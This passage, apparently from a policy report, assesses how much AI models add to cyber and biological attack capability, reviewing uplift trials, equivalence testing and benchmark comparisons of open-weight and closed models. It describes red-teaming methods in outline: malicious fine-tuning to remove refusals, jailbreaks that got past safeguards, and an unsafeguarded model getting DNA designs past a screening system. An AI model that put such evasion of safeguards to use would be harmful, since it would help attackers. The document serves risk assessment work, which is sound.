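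METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Money is less of an obstacle than it first appears, because most of the cost was fixed and adding another model was straightforward once the participants were in place. But each extra group in a four-group trial still needs its own participants.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "the same"

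Suppose a trial has 50 people per group, and 5 succeed with the open-weight model and 8 with the restricted model. The difference is not statistically significant, so the restricted model's developer could truthfully announce that the trial found no significant advantage for its model. But the 95% confidence interval (the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data) runs from 7 points in the open-weight model's favour to 19 points in the restricted model's. If the true rates were 10% and 20%, a trial this small would miss the difference about 70% of the time.

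Medical researchers have often claimed that two treatments were equivalent merely because they found no significant difference between them. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 reports from the 1990s that investigated whether two treatments were equivalent or concluded that they were. Researchers made this mistake in 59 of the reports (67%) and used a suitable test in only 23%.

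In an equivalence test, researchers choose a margin in advance, the largest difference they are willing to treat as unimportant. They then assume that the models differ by at least that much, and call them equivalent only if the data rule it out. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* sets out the usual method, which tests for a difference in each direction separately.

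A regulator only needs to test whether the open-weight model is worse by more than the margin, because it doesn't matter for this purpose if it is better. This one-sided test is called a noninferiority test, and *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* notes that it requires fewer people than the two-sided version. The open-weight model passes if the upper end of the 90% confidence interval for R − S is below the margin. In the trial with 50 people per group, the upper end is about 17 points, so the open-weight model would fail with a margin of 5 or even 15 points. The trial has shown neither that the models differ nor that they are interchangeable.

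*Equivalence and noninferiority trials* advises researchers to justify the margin before they begin. Researchers studying a restriction can use the harm formula to do this. In the earlier example, the restriction affected 400 attempts a year and each success cost $1 million, so a margin of 5 percentage points means treating up to $20 million of harm a year as unimportant. For an attack that could kill thousands of people, that margin would be far too wide.

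Ruling out a smaller advantage requires a larger trial. If people succeed 20% of the time with either model, a trial needs about 200 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a 10-percentage-point advantage, and about 790 per group for a 5-point advantage.

A badly designed trial can also pass this test. If a task is too hard for anyone to finish, every model looks equally good. The web-search group provides a check. If people with the unprotected restricted model do no better than people with web search, then either the model doesn't help with that task or the trial can't detect the help. Either way, a regulator should not conclude that the open-weight model is a good substitute on other tasks.

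### The best cyber trial with human participants

The strongest hacking trial of this kind is one that the research institute RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which half of the 157 participants were given access to leading closed models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half had no AI. Participants with different levels of skill worked through three simulated attacks, each divided into a chain of questions.

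On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical training. Hardly anyone finished the more difficult attacks, with or without AI. Most of the uplift estimates were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising in a trial this small. Even if half the participants were novices, each group would have had only about 40 of them, and the margin of error on an 18-point difference would be about 20 points.

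Novices gained most on the opening questions. Aguirre and colleagues think AI helped them more by getting them started, by teaching them the basics or giving them the confidence to continue, than by helping throughout the attack. If so, a freely available model may increase A, the number of people who attempt an attack, as well as their chance of success. A trial that recruits people and pays them to try cannot measure the increase in A.

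Half of the participants with AI encountered refusals, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. The trial therefore measured models with at least some of their safeguards working. It had no group without safeguards, so it can't show how much difference they made. It also lacked a group with an open-weight model, so it can't be used to calculate R − S.

It was also out of date within months. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) gave the same challenges to the coding tool Claude Code, running Opus 4.6 and a Sonnet model. With simple instructions that contained no real security knowledge, Claude Code solved every challenge in under an hour, compared with the eight hours the human participants had, and for less than $20 in total.

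The open-weight GLM-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.6 on AISI's short hacking tasks, but nobody has reported running it on RAND's challenges. If it does nearly as well as Opus 4.6 there, a beginner's chance of completing the harder attacks with a free model rose from close to zero to quite good in less than a year.

### What can distort the result

Researchers can't ask people to commit real crimes, so they use proxy tasks, and the result can depend on which task they choose. In 2026, open-weight models were nearly as good as closed ones at finding flaws but much worse at writing exploits, so a trial would have shown a small R − S if the task was finding flaws and a large one if it was writing exploits. The fairest task is the step where the attackers in question most often get stuck.

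Proxy tasks can also hide uplift by giving away part of the answer. For one difficult problem in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), the researchers gave participants the published paper the problem was based on. They recognised that this probably reduced the uplift they could measure, since finding the right paper is part of the work.

Volunteers differ from attackers in skill and motivation. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, warn that incentives can dramatically affect performance, and that bonuses may tempt control participants to use AI after hours. In a four-group trial, the open-weight group faces the same temptation. If its members use a strong closed model at home, the trial will overestimate S and underestimate R − S.

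Participants also need to know how to use AI. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected complete beginners to show little uplift, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of learning. Unskilled users can make a good model look no better than a poor one. Training everyone before assignment helps, and so does assigning people at random within each skill level, so that no group gets most of the experts. But a trial needs about four times as many people to test whether uplift differs between beginners and experts as it does to detect uplift overall.

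Eliciting the open-weight model's capabilities deserves as much effort as the rest of the trial. Specialists should first remove the model's refusals, give it good tools and, if well-resourced attackers are the concern, train it further. Both models should then run in the same interface. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), an unpolished voice and video system made some of the participants' problems worse. If only the open-weight group used such an interface, the trial would overstate R − S.

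The open-weight model has the advantage of staying the same throughout a trial, whereas a developer can change a closed model partway through. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing far more requests after an update and that the original version was no longer available.

Time limits usually favour the stronger model. Participants in *Helpful or Harmful?* had 30 minutes per problem, RAND's had eight hours, and those in the laboratory trial had 39 four-hour sessions. A weaker model may lead people to the same result after more mistakes, and a patient attacker has time to make them. Researchers should record whether and when each person finishes. If the open-weight group is still catching up when time runs out, the final gap overstates R − S for anyone with more time.

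Finally, models change faster than trials finish. Four new frontier models came out during the laboratory trial. METR's post proposes a large trial every six months, with quicker tests in between, but only where developers can still tighten safeguards after an unwelcome result, which rules out open-weight models. And if open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber, a new substitute may appear before researchers have published their results on the old one. The post also suggests a continuous trial that recruits new people as new models come out. Such a trial should keep adding people to the other groups too, because everyone is getting better at using AI.

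### Cheaper complements

When researchers can't let anyone carry out the task, they can ask for a written plan and have experts grade it. To test an unreleased model this way, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, asked 527 non-experts to plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. One group used only web search, another had the model from the start, and another planned with web search on one day and revised the plan with the model on the next.

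Technical and security experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. Gupta and colleagues set the standard for material uplift before collecting any data. A score had to rise by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of its scale, both for people who wrote a plan with the model and for people who revised one. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and they no longer met it in a retest after Amazon added safeguards.

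Grades carry more information than a pass or fail, so these studies can be smaller. If scores on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 2, about 63 people per group are enough to detect a one-point difference. But someone with a good plan may still fail to carry it out. In this study, nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the second day's improvement may have come from having another day to work. Gupta and colleagues also define uplift as what a model adds to publicly available research and tools, but their control group had no open-weight model, even though such models are publicly available.

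For computer tasks, researchers can run the models as agents without human participants, as RAND did the second time. One run through the whole set of challenges costs $20 or less, so 290 runs would cost under $6,000 per model. Researchers have to reset the target after each run because an agent can otherwise save time by building on a break-in that a different model left half finished, as Sperisen and colleagues observed.

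Agent runs, like other tests of models working alone, understate what a skilled attacker could do with a model's help. They also don't show whether a beginner could follow a model's advice in a laboratory. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) suggests a way to check how closely results from agents match those from people using AI. The researchers watched 41 people attempt new hacking challenges with AI at a live university competition, and ran agents on the same challenges.

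A regulator with a limited budget could start by running both models as agents on many tasks, then use human trials for the tasks where the models differ most or where people have to work with their hands. Whenever a better open-weight model comes out, the regulator can rerun the agent tests and get a new estimate of S within days.

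## What biology trials with people have found

No published biology trial has all four groups needed to measure R − S. Almost all compare AI with web search, and their results range from no detectable effect to large gains. AI helps people most with answering questions, sometimes helps with writing plans, and helps least with laboratory work.

### The first planning studies

In a 2023 classroom exercise, students without scientific training got chatbots to give them some relevant information. The exercise had no control group, so it couldn't show what they would have found without AI. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND study with a control group. Fifteen teams planned a hypothetical biological attack, some with web search alone and others with a chatbot as well, and experts judged how viable each plan was. The two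 groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in nearly two out of three such studies. RAND concluded that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk of an attack.

RAND's study had fifteen teams, too few to support a firm conclusion. Even if ten teams had AI and five did not, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI raised scores by at least 1.5 standard deviations, enough to lift an average team above about 93% of the teams without AI. RAND did not disclose which models it used.

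OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) compared web search alone with web search plus GPT-4. According to The Decoder, the participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 undergraduates who had taken at least one biology course. OpenAI found "at most a mild uplift" in how accurately people worked out the steps of creating a biological threat, and called the result too small to be conclusive. DailyAI's *OpenAI says GPT-4 could help you make a bioweapon, maybe* (2024) notes that the biologists used a research version of GPT-4 without its guardrails. A difference between the biologists' and students' results could therefore come from the biologists' training or from the missing guardrails.

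Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought both studies had too many limitations to settle anything and were more useful as a guide to designing better studies. Anthropic's trial of Claude 3 that year was even smaller. According to Gupta and colleagues' summary of earlier research, it involved 30 experts in three groups and found no significant uplift. Anthropic tested both the ordinary model and a version trained only to be helpful, but groups of about ten people were too small to show how much the refusal training mattered.

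### Anthropic's planning trials in 2025

The results changed when Anthropic tested its Claude 4 models. In that trial, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), contractors had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

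People with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and people with the smaller Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) adds that plans written with Claude 4 models had substantially fewer critical failures. A plan can score well on most points and still contain one mistake that would make it fail every time. After these and other tests, Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons, and it released the model with stricter protections.

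Each group had only 8 to 10 people. In a group of ten, one person who scores 50 points higher raises the average by five points, so a single talented or well-informed participant can noticeably change the ratio. The ratio also compares scores for written plans, and nobody knows how a score 2.53 times as high affects the chance of carrying out the plan. Anthropic calls written plans imperfect proxies because they leave out practical skill, access to materials and persistence.

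Few other developers were running trials of this kind. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed none for the six other companies it assessed. Those companies included Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, and OpenAI, whose GPT-4 study was by then 18 months old.

### From plans to laboratory work

Experimenters depend on tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to put into words, such as recognising unhealthy cells by eye. If novices can't learn this from a chatbot, better plans may not lead to more successful experiments.

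Anthropic ran a laboratory trial in 2024 with eight people and fairly basic procedures. AI gave no visible advantage, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, so there was little room for AI to help. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many experts had thought. A 2025 pilot with two groups of five people leaned in favour of AI but was too small to show much.

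The trial by Hong and colleagues is much stronger evidence, with 153 beginners and eight weeks in the laboratory. They used harmless materials to carry out five tasks that together stand in for making a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions, and had to pick the right supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI.

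Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with web search alone (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points in favour of web search to about 6 in favour of AI. The trial was too small to rule out the possibility that AI doubled the low success rate, but it ruled out the 15-point advantage that a panel of specialists and experienced forecasters had expected.

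AI appears to have helped with parts of the work. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in keeping cells alive and growing, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without (p = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, a statistically significant difference, but that comparison excludes people who dropped out.

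Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually completed the earlier ones. Pooling all five tasks, they estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% probability that the true value is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the credible interval). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

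Multiplying that ratio across a long project would be a mistake, because success on one task is not independent of success on the next: people who are good at one tend to be good at the others. Three tasks at 1.42 each would give an uplift of 1.42³, or about 2.9, but the same statistical model estimated the uplift for the three core tasks together at only 1.32, again with a wide interval (0.69 to 2.35).

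The participants' logs contain possible reasons why AI helped so little. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often produced wrong sequences or recommended the wrong reagents, errors that a beginner had no way of noticing. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than people who used it less. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to think that AI helped them less, while the group without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

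An attacker would also need to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, and combine all the steps into one project, none of which the trial included.

### Biology questions and tasks on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, published the same month, found far more uplift. It tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, ranging from multiple-choice questions to programming tasks that took hours. Ten of them had no scientific background and answered the questions over two months, alternating between web search and AI. The other 47 had technical training and usually did one programming task each, with or without AI.

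AI raised novices' average accuracy from about 5% to about 17%. On questions about working with human pathogens, they scored 41% with AI and 10% without. On questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, they scored 28% with AI and 5% without. People without AI did slightly better (58% to 53%) only on the long virology task for which the researchers had given everyone the relevant paper.

With AI, the novices beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The experts could use the internet but not AI, and they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half on at least three of the four tests. The extra time may explain part of the novices' lead.

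The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a test of molecular biology, the models scored 49% alone, while novices using them scored 25%. For people who do only about half as well as the model does alone, the difference between a restricted model and a slightly weaker substitute may be smaller than tests of the models alone suggest.

The models had their safeguards on, but about 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of trouble getting past them. This is discouraging for safeguards, though it relies on participants' own comments. Participants were also working on exam questions and programming tasks, many of which a student or researcher might reasonably ask about, so the result is weak evidence of how the same models would have responded to an open request for help with a weapon.

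### Amazon's larger planning trial

In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues published their trial of written plans, which tested an unreleased Amazon model. The trial's biology part alone had 139 participants, several times as many as Anthropic's trials. All had taken at least one college course in the life sciences, but none had finished a degree in the field. Each played a lone attacker with a small budget and planned everything from obtaining materials to avoiding capture. Forty-nine could use the model from the start, 45 could use it only to revise their plans, and 45 could not use it at all.

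The model produced no material uplift in biology for either new or revised plans. Amazon's standard for material uplift was demanding, so the model may still have provided a smaller benefit.

The graders' estimates also show how uncertain a judgement about an untested plan can be. Experts in the science gave the plans written or revised with the model an average 7% chance of delivering a weapon, while experts in terrorism and security put it at 25%. This gap is bigger than the effect of AI in many trials. A regulator who used the security experts' figure in the harm formula would get an answer more than three times as large as one who used the science experts' figure.

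### What "twofold uplift" means

Several of these studies report their main result as a ratio, but the harm formula uses a difference, and the same ratio can correspond to very different numbers of successful attacks. The table shows what happens when AI doubles the success rate, and how many people a trial would need in each group to have 80% power.

| Success with web search | Success with AI | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts | People needed per group |
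|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1 | about 23,500 |
| 1% | 2% | 10 | about 2,300 |
| 5% | 10% | 50 | about 430 |
| 30% | 60% | 300 | about 40 |

The change in the top row could still matter most if each success would kill many people. But no affordable trial could detect it directly, which is one reason researchers test easier tasks and grade partial progress.

Some of the ratios compare odds rather than success rates. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this is a ratio of odds. Going from 5% to 17% multiplies accuracy by about 3.4. The two kinds of ratio differ more at higher success rates. For somebody who already succeeds half the time, multiplying the odds by 4.16 raises the chance of success to 81%, which is only 1.6 times as high.

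Anthropic's figure of 2.53 is different again, because it is a ratio of average grades.

### Why the results differ

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns against directly comparing uplift figures from written tests with those from laboratory work. But some pairs of studies are similar enough that comparing them can narrow down why their results differ.

AI helped novices much more in the study of computer tasks than in the laboratory trial, most likely because the work was different. A novice can copy a correct answer from a model into a form, but in a laboratory he also has to carry out the procedure and notice when something has gone wrong. The age of the models can't explain the difference, because both studies tested much the same closed models from 2025 against a web-search baseline. Safeguards can't explain it either, because they were on in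 the computer study, while the laboratory trial had the classifiers off, which should have favoured the laboratory group.

Newer models probably account for some of the change in results between the planning studies of 2024 and Anthropic's in 2025. Anthropic concludes this by comparing its study with RAND's earlier experiment, which had a similar design but different participants and graders as well as different models. A more recent model does not guarantee a higher figure, since Amazon's later trial found no material uplift. Amazon's participants had to plan an entire attack and had six hours for a first plan, whereas Anthropic's had up to two days. Amazon's model may also have been weaker in biology.

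Experts tend to gain less from a model than novices do, in relative terms, because they already know much of what it could tell them, but they are better at spotting its mistakes and can act on its advice. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that well-resourced groups such as states may also gain little in relative terms, yet even a modest improvement could matter more in their hands because they have specialists and equipment. Most recent trials cover only novices, so a regulator shouldn't apply their results to a state weapons programme.

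Researchers have largely not measured how much safeguards reduce uplift in biology. Amazon's retest with added safeguards provides evidence mainly about radiological plans, because there was no material uplift in biology for the safeguards to reduce.

### The one trial with open-weight models

In November 2026 the American company Reflection AI released Beam, an open-weight model. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes a trial comparing Beam with Kimi K3, another open-weight model. Twenty people with no scientific education and at most an undergraduate degree had five hours to write a laboratory plan for recreating a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, without knowing which model they had. They had no web search and did no laboratory work. An expert graded the plans against 14 criteria.

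The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but nine of the ten people with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi K3 scored zero. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift in biology. The trial can't establish that, because it had no group without AI. The many zeros do suggest that most people with no scientific background make no progress on this task in five hours, even with a strong open-weight model. But for assessing the risk of rare catastrophes, the person who scored 56 matters more than the median. Two people out of ten got at least some credit with Kimi K3, and with so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

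Kimi K3 was the right baseline for deciding whether to release Beam, because attackers could already download Kimi K3. The trial didn't include a closed model, so it doesn't help in deciding whether to restrict one. The table shows what each of the main studies compared.

| Study | Participants | Baseline | Safeguards on the AI | Open-weight group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 15 teams | Web search | Not stated | Models not named |
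| OpenAI | 50 biologists, 50 students | Web search | Off for biologists | No |
| Anthropic, 2025 planning trials | 8–10 per group | Basic internet resources | Off | No |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Web search | Classifiers off | No |
| *LLM Novice Uplift* | 57 novices | Web search | On | No separate group |
| Gupta and colleagues | 139 novices in biology | Web search | Unreleased version | No |
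| Reflection AI | 20 novices | The other open-weight model | Not stated | Both groups |

The trials with a web-search baseline give an upper limit for R − S. An attacker with web search and an open-weight model should do at least as well as one with only web search, unless the model misleads him. The restricted model's advantage over the open-weight model is then no larger than its advantage over web search. The upper end of the confidence interval puts that limit at about 6 percentage points for the three core laboratory tasks. For the computer tasks, the limit is about 12 points on average, but 31 for the questions about human pathogens.

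The true figure could be anywhere between zero and those limits. The limits apply only to the closed models of 2025, and open-weight models have improved since then. By April 2026, Kimi K2.6 had passed GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model in the laboratory trial, on Epoch's general index. If open-weight models have also caught up with the 2025 models in biology, the laboratory trial is now better evidence about S than about R, because it shows roughly how much a free model adds to web search for a beginner. R would then depend on the closed models of 2026, which none of the laboratory trials described here used.

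## How open and closed models compare on biology tests

No trials compare people using open-weight models with people using closed ones, so the evidence on whether open models can substitute for closed ones in biology has to come from tests of the models alone. OpenAI ran the most thorough of these tests before it released GPT-OSS-120b in August 2025. It tried to find out how capable the model could become if somebody retrained it to cause harm, whereas developers had usually judged open-weight models by how often they refused dangerous requests.

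### OpenAI's worst-case test

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues call the method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without making it worse at ordinary science questions. They then trained it further on biology problems, with access to a web browser. They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but could not build such a model from scratch.

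The table shows how the retrained GPT-OSS did on OpenAI's four biology tests. The comparison models are a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse, and the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge of laboratory work | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in written procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
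| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | Level with all three, within the margin of error |
| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | Worse | Significantly better |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies the risks of new biotechnology, ran four tests of its own. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 percentage points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

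OpenAI concluded that releasing GPT-OSS might add a little to what open-weight models could do in biology but would not substantially advance it. It also noted that o3 was below the company's "High" threshold, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Both findings contributed to the decision to release GPT-OSS.

### Whether the conclusion holds

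The comparison was uneven because the three rival models received no such training. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore underestimated what a determined attacker could get out of those models. This error makes OpenAI's own decision to release GPT-OSS look safer, because if retraining would also have improved Kimi K2, GPT-OSS added even less danger than the tests suggested.

The same error is a problem for a regulator deciding whether to restrict a closed model, because it makes S look too low. The error may not be very large, though. Most of the improvement in GPT-OSS came from removing its refusals and giving it a browser, and the researchers partly allowed for both in the rival models by bypassing their refusals on the long-answer test and including a version of DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

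OpenAI's conclusion is weakest for troubleshooting, where GPT-OSS did significantly better than the other open-weight models even before any malicious training. Biologists based these questions on procedures from their own laboratories, which they changed enough that nobody could find them online. The test is therefore closer than most to the problems that stop a beginner in the lab. A regulator who cared mainly about troubleshooting could reasonably have decided that GPT-OSS did give attackers a better model than they could already download.

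The comparison with o3 is more relevant to restrictions. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, so an open-weight model caught up with it on SecureBio's tests in a little under four months, after expensive retraining. This is only one pair of models, both built by OpenAI, and the open-weight model was still behind on three of OpenAI's own four tests. By then, o3 was also not the most capable closed model, since OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, released in July, as High in biology.

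Attackers can now download GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so the comparison of GPT-OSS with the open-weight models of 2025 is mostly out of date. To estimate S today, someone would have to repeat the exercise on several of the strongest current models. Wallace and colleagues also advised developers to consider absolute risk, because small increases can add up over a series of releases.

### The Virology Capabilities Test and its relatives

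The best-known biology test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in 2025. Its 322 questions concern laboratory experiments that have gone wrong, and some include photographs. For each one, a model has to pick every correct statement from a list. The questions cover practical knowledge that is hard to find in print, but leave out overtly hazardous material.

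Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on the same questions.

SecureBio has since added three written tests. The table gives SecureBio's results for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 and for the model that followed it. The first set comes from SecureBio's April 2026 assessment, and the second from its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

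| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting virology experiments | 52.0% | about 54% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Basic laboratory methods | 56.2% | about 60% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Work with pathogens of high concern | 64.7% | – |
| World Class Biology | Rare knowledge held by a few specialists | 53.2% | about 68% |

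GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every human expert on all four tests, so comparison with experts can no longer separate the best models from each other.

Small errors in these scores can shift the estimated lag by months. The best OpenAI score on the virology test rose by about ten points in the 14 months between o3 and GPT-5.6 Sol. At that pace, a four-point error shifts the estimate by more than five months. Errors of this size are plausible. In its later report, SecureBio put GPT-5.6 Sol about nine points above GPT-5.5 on World Class Biology. That implies GPT-5.5 scored about 59%, six points higher than the pre-release version scored in April.

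Refusals also distort the comparison. The closed model Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions about human pathogens, and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. Suppose a closed model refuses 35% of a test and gets 70% of the rest right. If refusals count as wrong answers, it scores 45.5% and appears weaker than an open-weight model that answers everything and gets 50% right. SecureBio therefore also reports accuracy on just the questions a model answered, but these may be easier than the ones it refused. The fairest comparison uses versions of both models that don't refuse, and for a closed model only the developer can provide one.

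### Scores for open-weight models

CAISI gave GLM-5.2 two general science tests in July 2026, alongside another open-weight model and three closed ones with their filters off.

| Test | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 91.4% | 90.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| FrontierScience | 74.5% | 73.5% | 79.5% | 79.0% | 83.0% |

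GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. All five models answer nearly every question correctly, so a closed model can show little lead on it. The FrontierScience problems used here, which are in the style of science olympiads, separate the models somewhat better. Mythos Preview's lead of 8.5 points over GLM-5.2 is just large enough to be hard to attribute to chance, while GPT-5.5's lead of 4.5 points could be due to chance.

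These results make it unlikely that GLM-5.2 is far behind in textbook science. They are weak evidence of whether it can help someone fix a failing experiment, which CAISI did not report testing. AISI and CAISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 later that month covered only cyber.

The safety nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relies on TechCrunch's account of the tests. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks, which have both legitimate and harmful uses.

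### How readily the models answer

CAISI also put sensitive biology questions to GLM-5.2 and to US models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, this time with their public safeguards in place. GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the US models, but less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. Publicly known jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed.

CAISI measured compliance and detail, but not whether the answers were accurate. A long, specific answer may be wrong, and the beginners in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial often had no way of noticing such errors, so the result is weak evidence about S. It matters most for an attacker who uses a hosted copy of GLM-5.2 and has to deal with its refusals. The refusals don't limit someone who runs the model on his own servers. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI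 Model Risk Management*, report that people have retrained thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

A broader test had similar results. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes 542 prompts written by specialists with doctorates, of which 398 are requests for information that a model should not give the general public. Across 52 models, the share of those 398 requests refused ranged from under 10% to nearly all. Every open-weight model refused fewer than half.

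Closed models also vary in how often they refuse high-risk prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of them after its limited release, while the best performers refuse over 90%. Refusal rates can also change without notice. Over about three months, Gemini 3.1 Pro began refusing far more of the dangerous prompts, while GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 refused fewer.

For a closed model, these differences affect b, the fraction of attackers who get past the safeguards. Refusal rates measure b only loosely, since an attacker can rephrase a request or look for a jailbreak. In the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to get one leading system to answer requests about biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. With another system, released six months later, they needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new technique. If few attackers can do that, releasing a closed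 model to the public may add little biological danger, even when the model is much better than any open-weight one.

### Why the cyber lag does not carry over

Some evidence suggests that open models might lag closed ones by a similar amount in biology and cyber. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* points out that scores in the two fields have risen together across successive models, which makes the cyber lag a reasonable first guess for biology. But the lags could still differ, because open-weight developers could copy one skill faster than the other even if both improve together in closed models.

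Open models might lag in hazardous biology partly because distillation transfers little of what a closed model's filters block. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that a model trained on Claude's outputs would learn little about advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block outputs on that subject. AISI describes biological misuse as one of the most heavily defended areas, so by the same reasoning the lag in hazardous biology would be long. Nobody appears to have tested this for biology.

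Even a correctly measured lag in test scores would mean something different in biology than in hacking. A model that writes a working exploit can use it at once, but someone making a biological weapon also has to obtain materials and equipment and do the laboratory work. Suppose, using invented figures, that a plan is sound 60% of the time with the restricted model and 40% with an open-weight one. If a hacker with a sound plan succeeds half the time, R − S is 10 percentage points. If the remaining steps in biology succeed 1% of the time, R − S is 0.2 points. The smaller gap could still matter more if each biological attack did far more damage.

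The model can affect some of these obstacles, however. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences. SecureBio found that a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without refusals could usually get a design past one commercial screening system, using a known method that would be inconvenient in practice. The version with safeguards refused the task. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports the first serious bipartisan bill in the US Congress to require such screening. Better screening would lower both R and S, and so reduce what any restriction on a model can achieve.

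*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that laboratory skill could also become less of an obstacle as automated laboratories mature, and treats the automated execution of narrow, well-defined procedures as a near-term concern. If that happened, a regulator who had assumed that the last steps succeed 1% of the time would have to revise that figure as well as the model scores.

### Leaving biology out of the training data

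Developers can try to keep a model from learning hazardous biology by filtering its training data. This is appealing for open-weight models because an attacker can run the model without a separate filter, but would have to teach it any knowledge it lacks.

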